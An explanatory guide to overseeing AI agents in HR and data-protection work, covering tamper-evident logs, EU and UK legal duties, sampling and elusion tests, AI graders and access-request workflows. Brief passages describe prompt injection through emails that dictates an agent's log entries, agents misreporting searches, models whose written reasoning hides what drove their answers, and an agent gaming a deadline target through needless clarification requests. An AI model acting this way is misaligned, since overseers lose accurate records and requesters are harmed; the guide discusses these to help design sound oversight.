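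The log entry should give the ground and the reasons briefly. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* describes a tension between detailed audit trails and legal privilege, the protection for confidential communications with lawyers. If the withheld email had contained a solicitor's advice, an entry summarising that advice would have disclosed it to everyone with access to the log. An entry reading "Legal advice, confirmed by the company's lawyers" is enough.

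### Why the agent should not write its own log

An agent that skips a mailbox by mistake may still report having searched it. Worse, someone can hide instructions for the agent in an email, an attack known as prompt injection, and those instructions could include what to write in the log.

The usual solution is a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the company's systems. When the agent asks to search a mailbox, for example, the gateway checks the agent's permissions, logs the request, passes it on and records the result. The agent can't write to the log or delete anything from it. The log is complete only if the agent has no other route to those systems.

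The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, mentions that people can follow an agent in real time by watching it navigate a browser or by reading a window in which it describes what it is doing. The second method depends on the agent's description being accurate. The chapter also warns that opaque tool calls and unplanned steps can make it much harder to understand which data a system is using and where it makes decisions. A bought-in screening tool may make dozens of tool calls on the supplier's servers while the employer's gateway records a single request. Navaie therefore advises organisations to require trace-level logging in their contracts with suppliers.

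### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The example labels the agent's stated reason "unverified" because a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

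In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a similar problem in hiring. They asked several models to screen candidates and added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. The models then favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so an employer that kept only the stated reasons would have found nothing wrong.

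Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and their stated reasoning may be a better or worse guide to how they reach decisions. An employer can't tell which by reading it, because a misleading explanation can be as fluent as an accurate one.

Stated reasons are still worth keeping because an investigator may notice from them that the model misread a date or confused two people with the same surname. But they only record what the model wrote. To find out what drove a score, the investigator needs the original input and the exact versions, so that they can change one fact and run the application again. This is possible only while the supplier still offers that model.

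### Making later changes detectable

Someone may want to alter a log after a complaint arrives, and an ordinary database lets an administrator do so without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes the alteration detectable. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different code, and a good formula makes it infeasible to find other data with the same code.

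```
hash 1 = hash of (entry 1)
hash 2 = hash of (entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = hash of (entry 3 + hash 2)
```

With invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer), the chain works like this:

1. The software writes entry 1, computes its hash, 7c1e, and stores the two together.
2. It writes entry 2, copies 7c1e into it, and computes a hash of the whole entry, b940.
3. It writes entry 3, copies b940 into it, and gets 52fa.
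4. Months later, someone changes "withhold" to "release" in entry 2. A checking program recomputes the hash and gets e18d, which doesn't match the stored b940.
5. The person could replace b940 with e18d in entry 2, but entry 3 still contains b940. To hide the change, they have to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

An administrator with full control of the log could do that. They could also delete the most recent entries, since what remains would still be a valid chain. The organisation therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to somewhere the administrator can't reach, such as an outside timestamping service. If it does this every evening, nobody can alter yesterday's entries without producing a mismatch, though they could still alter today's. It should also record which hash formula it used, so that it can switch if researchers find a weakness.

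A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault made the gateway record five searched mailboxes when the agent had searched four, the chain would protect the wrong number from alteration. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves the chain intact.

Separate records help with both problems. The employer can compare the log with its mail server's own count of messages. If the log contains 9,500 rejections and the server sent 9,612 rejection emails, 112 people received a rejection that isn't in the log.

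### What the law requires

The AI Act divides the logging duties for high-risk systems between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. An employer that builds its own screening agent can be both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

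Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many older guides give the previous date, 2 August 2026. The exception for systems already in service also applies to logging, so some private employers may never have these duties for their current tools.

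The duties are also limited. Article 12 lists in detail what logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require CV-screening software to record who reviewed what, and it doesn't mention tamper evidence. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An employer whose vendor holds all the logs could therefore comply and still have none to show a rejected applicant, so it should secure access to them in the contract.

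Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says many teams would point to an organisational chart as proof. It recommends instead showing a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

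None of this covers the agent that answers access requests, which isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. There the duty comes from the GDPR, which requires a controller to be able to show that it complies and, under Article 30, to keep records of processing activities that a regulator can demand to see. Organisations usually keep these as a general register of what they do with data, but the EU's Court of Justice has treated a bank's log of individual look-ups as records of this kind.

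The ICO's call for evidence of October 2026 is more specific about agents. Legal 500 reports that the ICO wants organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and that it suggests logging as one way to do this. Throughout, the call stresses being able to identify what a particular agent did, what authority it acted under and what data it used. It doesn't prescribe a log format. According to TLT, the ICO is asking organisations how they track agents' actions in practice.

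### Standards that are nearly finished

Two standards should eventually make these duties more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and ties it to article 12. A company that follows a European standard recognised under the AI Act can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither standard was final in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was out for comment by national standards bodies. DIN, the German standards body, now gives the international standard a 2026 edition number on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft.

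CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of EN 18229-1, covers which events to log, including those that help a deployer monitor the system, as well as log storage, retention, protection and privacy. It is written mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so an employer will mostly use it to question vendors. The draft is marked as subject to change without notice, so an employer buying software this winter should ask for the log fields it needs by name.

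### Logs are personal data too

The example entry concerns at least the requester, the colleague who complained and the reviewer. A log that copied the email would create a second store of sensitive material, possibly open to engineers who have no access to the HR mailbox. Data-protection law applies to the log as well as the mailbox, so the organisation has to limit what it records, who can read the records and how long it keeps them.

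The simplest way to record less is to log a document's number and hash instead of copying its text. The hash shows which version the reviewer saw. This fails if someone later edits or deletes the original, so the organisation may need to keep a sealed copy for disputed cases.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. It allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them, and the organisation must justify the period it chooses. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. Six months is often too short. An employer that rejects an applicant in January and deletes the logs in July has met the minimum, but if the applicant's lawyer writes in August, the employer can't show how it made the decision. Some places set a much longer minimum, such as California, which requires records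 of automated employment decisions to be kept for four years.

Different parts of a log can have different deletion dates. An employer might start from something like this and adjust it to local law:

| Part of the log | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text that the agent read and wrote | Investigators, with permission for that case | Six months after the case closes, unless there is a dispute |
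| Entries without that text | The managers responsible for the process, and the DPO | When the time for legal claims has passed |
| The list linking reviewer codes to names | One named manager, and the DPO | With the entries |
| Individual reviewers' timings | Whoever runs the oversight tests | After six months, keeping only team figures |

Deleting an old entry breaks the hash chain just as tampering does. One solution is to store the personal data outside the chain and keep in the chain only a hash of the data combined with a long random number. If the data were hashed alone, someone could hash every name in the staff directory and look for a match. When the deletion date arrives, the organisation destroys the data and the random number, and the chain stays intact.

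It isn't always clear whether a leftover code still counts as personal data. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU wants a new GDPR provision on when people remain identifiable after a code replaces their name. Until that becomes law, it is safer to give the codes a deletion date as well. The organisation can close the hash chain every month, delete the oldest months whole, and keep only the final hash from each deleted month.

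### The right to see who looked

If logs are personal data, people can ask for them. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Pankki S* (2023), case C-579/21. J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him, and in May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked, exactly when, and why.

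The bank explained that a customer whom J.M. advised was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. Its internal audit department had checked whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest, and cleared him. But the bank refused to name the employees involved, and the Finnish regulator supported the refusal on the ground that the log data related to those employees and not to J.M.

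The Court held that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes of the look-ups, because without them he couldn't check whether they were lawful. It noted that logs also show how often and how intensively staff consulted the data, which helps a person judge whether the stated purpose was the real one. J.M. had this right even though the look-ups took place before the GDPR applied, because he made his request afterwards.

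J.M. had no general right to the names. The GDPR entitles people to know the recipients of their data, but employees who act under the controller's authority and on its instructions are not recipients. A person can obtain the employees' identities only if this is essential for exercising their rights effectively, and the controller must take the employees' rights into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but didn't claim that the employees had acted without instructions. The Court pointed out that he could complain to the regulator, which can demand the information from the bank.

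Denmark's regulator changed its practice on logs after the Court's ruling. According to Clemens Advokatfirma's *Insight Into Personal Data Processing Includes Log Files* (2025), the regulator's rule of thumb is that a controller must disclose an employee's identity if the requester gives a specific purpose. That looks easier to satisfy than the Court's test, so one answer may not suit every EU country where an employer operates. As with SCHUFA, UK courts don't have to follow the Court's ruling.

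The former employee could therefore send a second request, asking what the company did with their files while answering the first. The company would have to give the dates and purposes of the searches, but usually not the privacy officer's name. Reviewer codes such as R07 help the company disclose an extract of the log without identifying its staff. The Court's reason for protecting employees doesn't apply to the agent, which has no privacy. Someone must still read the extract before it goes out, since the words "confidential complaint by a colleague" could reveal what the company lawfully withheld.

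### Monitoring the reviewers

A log that shows how long reviewers took and what they changed is also a tool for monitoring employees. The EDPS checklist for organisations includes recording every override, measuring operators' average reaction time, documenting how often operators agree with one another, and auditing decision logs periodically.

Logged review times need careful interpretation. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word document takes more than 12 minutes to read. A reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds hasn't read all of it, though they may have needed only one paragraph. If the document stays open for 15 minutes, the reviewer may have been reading carefully or taking a phone call. Review times are better evidence that a whole team has too little time than that one person is careless.

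They can also change the behaviour they measure. Reviewers ranked by speed will approve more, and reviewers given a minimum time will leave documents open. Recording alone can discourage overrides, as it did in the Polish employment service. The EDPS wants failures to lead to root-cause analysis, not scapegoating. An employer can support this by using reviewers' individual figures to plan training and workload, and keeping those figures out of routine appraisals.

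The law limits this monitoring too. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that read an employee's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights said national courts should examine whether the employer gave notice beforehand and had legitimate reasons, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer can probably justify recording how long each document was open as evidence of meaningful review, but filming reviewers' faces to check their attention would be much harder to justify.

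If the employer uses AI to evaluate the reviewers' performance, that software is itself a high-risk system under the AI Act. From December 2027 the employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. Reviewers can also ask to see their own records. The Court held in *Pankki S* that J.M. being both an employee and a customer did not affect the right of access, so R07 can request their own timings from the log.

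## Checking outputs by sampling

Even a complete log does not show how often the system was wrong. An organisation that lets steps run without a human can rarely check every output, so it has to rely on a random sample.

Sampling measures how well a system performs overall, but it does not protect each person the system deals with. If 1% of the 9,500 rejections in the hiring example are wrong, 95 people have unfairly lost their chance of an interview, and a random sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The employer can invite those three, but the other 92 stay rejected unless the result leads the employer to reopen the whole batch. Spot checks also do not make the unchecked decisions any less automated in law.

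### What a clean sample proves

If checkers find no errors in n randomly chosen outputs, the system may still make errors that the sample missed by chance. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that one random output is right is 1 - p, and the chance that all n are right is (1 - p)^n. This chance falls as the error rate rises.

By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to:

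```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

The shortcut, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to -3. Doctors use it too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for samples of more than 30.

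| Outputs checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If checkers find one error in 300 outputs, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If they find three, it rises to about 2.6%.

### Choosing a number instead of a percentage

The EDPS checklist recommends auditing decision logs at a defined sample rate and gives 10% of the total as an example. A 10% sample is more informative when the total is larger. If there are 200 outputs and all 20 in the sample are right, the true error rate could still be as high as nearly 14% (or about 13% after correcting for the sample's share of the total). With 20,000 outputs, an error-free sample of 2,000 lowers that upper limit to 0.15%.

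The same rule therefore gives a small employer almost no information and may make a large one check more outputs than it needs to. At ten minutes per check, 2,000 outputs take about 333 hours, while 300 take 50. It makes more sense to choose the error rate the organisation needs to rule out and divide 3 by that rate to get the sample size. To rule out an error rate above 2%, it needs a sample of about 150 outputs with no errors, whether the system produced 5,000 or 500,000.

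Sampling saves little work when the total is small. An employer with 200 outputs would have to check 126 of them and find no errors to be 95% confident that the 200 contained no more than two errors. It might as well check all 200. It could also pool several months of outputs and sample from those, as long as the system didn't change during that time.

### How a clean sample can mislead

A sample can easily miss rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of containing one (1 - 0.999^300). For a 95% chance, the sample would have to be about 3,000. A company therefore can't rely on sampling to catch a serious error in time, such as sending a colleague's medical note to the former employee. This is another reason to have a person approve each reply before it is sent.

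The formula is also valid only if checkers recognise every error they see, which they don't. If they spot 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). Even 80% may be optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law-journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If checkers miss 75% of errors, the limit rises from 1% to 4%.

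Errors also cluster within requests. An agent that confuses the former employee with someone of the same name may mishandle every document in that request. Three hundred documents from ten requests therefore provide less information than 300 documents from 300 requests. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of documents from each request and r is the correlation between errors in the same request. With 30 documents from each of ten requests and a modest correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 77 independent documents. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, the upper limit on the error rate is just under 4%.

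All of this depends on the sample being random. If a manager checks the first 20 cases each Monday, or whatever a colleague forwards, the result applies only to cases like those. Software should pick the cases after the AI has finished with them, so that nobody can take extra care over the ones that will be checked.

An organisation can also mislead itself by sampling again after a bad result. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. But a manager who draws up to ten samples and stops at the first one without errors has about a 40% chance of getting one. Recording every sample, including those with errors, prevents this.

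### Checking risky cases more often

A simple random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent classifies 20,000 documents for access requests in a year, and 400 of them are withheld. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 withheld documents. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 20, the error rate among withheld documents could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

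Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most litigation and would stratify only where there is reason to believe that groups differ. There usually is such a reason in data-protection and HR work. Reviewers should sample refusals, cases with special category data and cases where the system had low confidence at a higher rate. The EDPS also wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes, so an employer should check people the system passed as well as people it rejected.

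Each document belongs in only one group, so one that fits several goes into the first that applies. The results for the 20,000 documents might look like this:

| Group | Documents | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 400 | 200 | 12 | 24 |
| Special category data | 1,600 | 200 | 8 | 64 |
| Low confidence | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 16,000 | 400 | 2 | 80 |
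| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 268 |

The checkers found 32 errors in 1,000 documents, but it would be wrong to report an error rate of 3.2%, because they deliberately looked where errors were likely. Each group's result has to count in proportion to the group's size:

```
overall error rate = sum over groups of
   (group size / total) x (errors found / documents checked)
```

Here that gives an estimated 268 errors in 20,000 documents, or about 1.3%. Each error found stands for two documents in the withheld group but 40 in the largest group. Finding two errors in the largest group's sample of 400 is consistent with anything from about 10 to 290 errors among its 16,000 documents, so most of the uncertainty comes from the group that looks safest. Cutting that group's sample to save money would make the overall figure nearly useless.

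Cases with high confidence scores need checking too. If checkers look only at cases the system flagged as uncertain, they will never find the errors it failed to flag.

### The elusion test

The hardest errors to notice are in the material a system sets aside. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for more than a decade in American litigation, where each side must hand over relevant documents and software helps find them among millions. To learn what the software missed, they have people read a random sample of the documents it set aside.

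Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. People often assume that 5% elusion means 95% recall. Ahmadia and four colleagues (three of the five work for the review-software company Relativity) give a counterexample. Software searches a million documents and discards 900,000. If 5% of those are relevant, it has missed 45,000. It found the other 55,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 55%.

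```
missed = elusion x size of the discarded pile

recall = found / (found + missed)
```

An employer can run the same test on the 9,500 applications outside the top 500. Suppose experienced recruiters read 300 of them and judge that six deserved an interview. Elusion is then 2%, and even this low rate implies about 190 strong candidates among the 9,500. If 250 of the top 500 were strong, the software found 250 of about 440 strong candidates, a recall of about 57%. Because the recruiters found only six, the true recall could be from about 38% to 78%.

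The same elusion rate can go with very different recall, depending on how much relevant material there was to find. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a test in which lawyers read 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and found five relevant ones. That elusion rate of 1.3% implies about 1,300 missed documents, but the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant ones, so recall was about 96%. In another example, from Ahmadia and colleagues, elusion was half as high, at 0.67%, yet recall was 67% because only about 10,000 of the 500,000 documents in the collection were relevant. Even with 1,500 discarded documents checked, the plausible range for recall was 41% to 83%.

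Estimating recall with a margin of error of five percentage points requires a sample that contains about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read over 19,000 documents to find that many. Many people mistakenly use 385, the figure from statistics calculators, as the size of the whole sample.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling what reviewers have already examined. In the hiring example, if a second review confirms only 200 of the 250 supposedly strong candidates, recall drops from 57% to 51%.

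Access requests produce large discarded piles too. TCDI, a company that sells document-review services, describes a matter with more than 13,400 emails and attachments. Deduplication and AI removed over 10,000 of these before anyone read them. TCDI considers this step low-risk because it can trace every exclusion to a defined rule or workflow, but a clear rule can still exclude the wrong email. If checkers read 300 of the 10,000 discarded documents and found nothing relevant, the full set could still contain about 100 relevant documents. Exact duplicates should be removed before sampling, since discarding them loses nothing.

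An elusion test covers only material that the agent looked at. If the agent never searched the line manager's mailbox, the emails in it aren't in the discarded pile, so no sample of that pile will contain them. A checker has to search a few of the unsearched systems separately.

### Deciding in advance when to stop the system

A sample is useful only if a bad result leads to action. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit for AI, the ICO expects an organisation to write down its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. If accuracy falls below the accepted level, the ICO suggests returning to manual review. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise deciding before the test what result will trigger remedial work. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep the system running can find a reason to accept a bad result.

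An acceptance rule sets how many outputs to check and how many errors will stop the system. The table shows how likely two such rules are to stop the system with a sample of 300 outputs.

| True error rate | Chance of stopping, if one error is enough | Chance of stopping, if it takes four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 7% |
| 1% | 95% | 35% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 85% |
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

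An employer that tolerates an error rate of 0.5% but not 2% would do better with the four-error rule, because the one-error rule would keep stopping a system that works well enough. The four-error rule still allows a system with a 2% error rate to continue about one time in seven. If that is too often, the employer has to check more outputs, since lowering the number of errors that triggers a stop would cause more false alarms.

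Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the employer applies the four-error rule every month to a system with a 0.5% error rate, there is about a 55% chance of at least one unnecessary stop within a year. This is usually manageable, since staff can handle cases by hand for a few days while someone examines the four errors. Checkers can also stop the system as soon as they find the fourth error, without finishing the sample.

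It only makes sense to count errors together if they are similarly serious. A misspelt job title shouldn't count the same as a disclosure of someone's health record, so many organisations will want a limit of several for minor errors and one for serious errors. After a repair, the organisation has to draw a new sample from the affected cases to see whether the repair worked.

### Sampling after an update

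A sample applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If an employer finds no errors in 2,000 outputs and the supplier then replaces the model, those outputs are no evidence about the new one. After 50 error-free outputs from the new version, its error rate could still be almost 6%.

Ahmadia and colleagues would consider validating again whenever the model or its instructions change, or when the documents change substantially. The documents can change even if the software does not, for example when an employer that has only hired engineers starts hiring nurses. The ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* tells organisations to control and log new releases, and to investigate if releases are too frequent, because that may mean nobody is testing them properly. The EDPS adds that an update can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete, so the organisation should reassess its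 human oversight.

No settled standard exists for how often to sample after that. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of federal agencies and about 200 outside experts for NIST, the US standards institute. It concluded that best practice was still at an early stage, and listed the timing of checks and the balance between human and automated checks as open questions. Participants also complained that suppliers released new features faster than they could set up monitoring for them.

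Before the update goes live, the employer can run the new version on the same cases it used to test calibration and have someone examine why the old and new versions disagree on any of them. After launch, the employer can check a large share of the first real outputs, then a smaller share once it has found enough without errors.

After that, a small daily sample is better than a large quarterly one. Twelve outputs per working day add up to 300 in five weeks. If an unannounced change raised the error rate to 10%, there would be a 72% chance of at least one error in the first day's sample, and about a 92% chance by the end of the second day. With a quarterly sample, the fault could go unnoticed for three months.

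### Who should check, and why blind

Checkers must be able to recognise a mistake. Someone who knows data-protection law should check redactions, and someone who has recruited for similar jobs should check rejected applications. Checkers also need some independence from the work they check. A recruiter shouldn't check their own approvals, and Ahmadia and colleagues quote guidance that the person who writes an AI system's instructions should not review the cases used to test it. The ICO wants reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. If an outside firm does the checking, the ICO expects the organisation to verify that the checks take place as agreed.

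Like reviewers, checkers should judge a case before they see the system's answer. This is harder in an elusion test, because recruiters who know that all 300 applications come from the rejected pile already know the system's answer. The employer can mix in some applications that the system accepted and remove the scores from all of them.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend following the blind check with a second pass, in which the checkers see the system's answer wherever it differs from theirs and may change their minds. Sometimes the system was right and the checker misread the document. An outsider can use a log of these changes to see how often checkers reverse themselves and whether they gave in to the system too readily.

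Having two people check the same sample separately also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, and eight of the errors are on both lists. Anna caught eight of Ben's ten, so her detection rate is about 80%. If she caught 12 errors at that rate, the sample contains about 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one that neither noticed.

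```
estimated total = (errors found by A x errors found by B)
                  / errors found by both
```

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. It will also be too low if both checkers tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a name hidden in an attachment.

### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI system can grade every output for a fraction of what human checkers cost. The evidence suggests that it catches a useful share of errors but misses many, and that adding more AI graders helps less than people expect.

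Having a model check its own answer is the cheapest arrangement, but it works badly. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that nearly every combination of model and instructions did worse after the model reviewed its first judgement. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and some of the declines were tiny.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews by the same model in a new session with reviews by models from other companies. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. However, that was not significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement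 may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. Even the best pairing missed more than 40% of the errors. The experiment was small and included no HR files or access requests.

More graders add little if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same correction used for clustered documents, three judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.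 A panel of ten judges, made by giving five smaller models two sets of instructions each, had less correlated errors and provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

AI graders from different companies made errors that were about as correlated as those of graders from a single company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of grader also share errors. General language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model, even when set to high effort. If three AI graders all approve a redaction, an organisation shouldn't treat that as three independent opinions.

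Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. An organisation can build this into its sampling by treating the AI grader's verdict as another way to divide outputs into groups. Suppose a grader reads 20,000 outputs and flags 600. Human checkers then examine a random sample from each group:

| Grader's verdict | Outputs | Checked by people | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
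|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Passed | 19,400 | 300 | 3 | 194 |

The estimated error rate is 434 out of 20,000, or about 2.2%, and the grader caught roughly 55% of the errors. The sample of passed outputs is an elusion test of the grader. Without it, the organisation would know about the 240 errors among the flagged outputs but not the estimated 194 among those that passed.

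## Supervising an access or erasure request from start to finish

The former employee's request passes through ten steps, and each one depends on those before it.

| Step | What an AI system can do | Typical error | Who is harmed | Reversible? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and deadline | Spot requests, open cases, start the clock | Misses a request inside a grievance letter | Requester | Usually | Open a case when in doubt; sample other messages |
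| Identity | Compare details with HR records | Accepts an impostor | The real employee | Not after the reply goes out | Confirm through contact details already on file |
| Search | Query mailboxes, chat and files | Skips a system or a nickname | Requester | Yes, if someone notices | Officer checks the search plan |
| Duplicates | Remove exact copies | Drops a near-copy with an extra comment | Requester | Yes, if someone notices | Remove only exact copies automatically |
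| Relevance | Sort documents | Discards an email that discusses the requester without a name | Requester | Yes, if someone notices | Sample the discarded documents |
| Other people's data | Flag passages about colleagues | Reveals who gave evidence | Colleague | No | Officer decides |
| Exemptions | Flag possible legal advice | Releases it, or withholds too much | Company or requester | Only if it withheld too much | Officer or lawyer decides |
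| Redaction | Propose passages to black out | Misses one | Colleague | No | Officer reads the whole reply |
| Reply | Draft the letter, assemble the files | Wrong address or attachment | Requester and colleagues | No | Officer sends it |
| Record | Assemble the case record | Leaves a gap | Requester and company | Rarely | Separate software writes the log |

Checking a sample is suitable for the search and sorting steps because the company can repair an omission if anyone finds it. But a person has to approve every redacted reply before the company sends it, since a disclosure can't be taken back.

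### Intake and the deadline

According to the ICO's *A guide to subject access*, people can make an access request in writing, aloud or on social media, as long as it is clear that they want their own personal information. An agent that monitors only the privacy mailbox will miss a request such as "and send me everything you hold on me" at the end of a letter to a manager.

The UK's one-month limit starts when the company receives the request or, if it needed to ask for proof of identity, when that proof arrives. If the company asks what the requester wants, the clock stops that day and restarts the day after the answer arrives. An agent with a target for meeting deadlines could meet it by asking every requester for clarification. The ICO accepts such questions only when the company reasonably needs the answer, so a person should approve every message that pauses or extends the deadline.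 The company must also explain any extension to the requester within the first month.

Lawyers report that AI is adding to this work. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* (data subject access requests) describes requests growing in volume and complexity, and Ropes & Gray's *Ctrl+C, Ctrl+Comply* attributes part of a sustained rise to machine-generated requests. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that public bodies have the same problem with freedom-of-information requests, some of which misquote the law.

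Official figures are only indirect evidence. The ICO's *Performance overview* shows that data-protection complaints rose by 81% in a year, from 42,315 to 76,743, but that total covers every kind of complaint.

Osborne Clarke's *GDPR for HR* (2025) reports that the ICO has encouraged organisations to raise the apparent use of AI with the requester early and try to agree a narrower search. This is sensible when a request lists forty categories of data and the person wants one set of meeting notes. If the requester refuses to narrow it, the company must still make a reasonable search. Using software that gives AI-written requests lower priority would be a mistake, since AI also helps people who struggle with formal letters.

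### Checking who is asking

An impostor who passes the identity check receives the whole file. The former employee's ex-partner may know their date of birth and staff number and have an old payslip, so matching those details proves little. A scanned passport is weak evidence too, because AI tools can produce convincing fakes.

A better check is to send a confirmation message to an address or phone number the company held before the request arrived. Software can do this alone, but a person should take over if the contact details changed recently, if nobody replies, or if someone else is making the request on the employee's behalf. In the last case, the company needs evidence that this person has authority to act for the employee.

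The ICO wants organisations to ask for formal identification only where necessary, and EU law requires any request for extra information to be proportionate, so the company should not demand a passport from everyone. It must also check that the files belong to the requester, since two employees may have the same name.

### Searching and sorting

UK law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, and a company that leaves something out must be able to show why searching for it would have been disproportionate. The ICO's *How do we find and retrieve the relevant information?* explains that emails in a "Deleted items" folder are still covered by a request, and that work messages on employees' own phones can be too. Archives and backups aren't exempt, and the company should make the same effort to search them as it would for its own purposes.

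An agent connected only to live mailboxes can't meet that standard. The officer who checks its search plan should therefore start from a list of the company's systems and look at the agent's results afterwards.

It can be hard to judge which information is relevant to a request. The ICO gives the example of an employee whom colleagues copied into 2,000 emails. If the emails contain nothing else about the employee, the company can disclose the name and email address and explain that they appear on 2,000 emails. But it must provide a copy of any email that discusses the employee, redacted if necessary. An agent that treats all 2,000 alike will either overwhelm the requester with irrelevant emails or leave out those that discuss them.

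The best recent evidence on sorting comes from litigation. The law firm Redgrave tested a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry, judging it against an expert's reading of a random 1,000. The tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, compared with 64.4% for a process in which junior lawyers reviewed documents selected by older machine learning.

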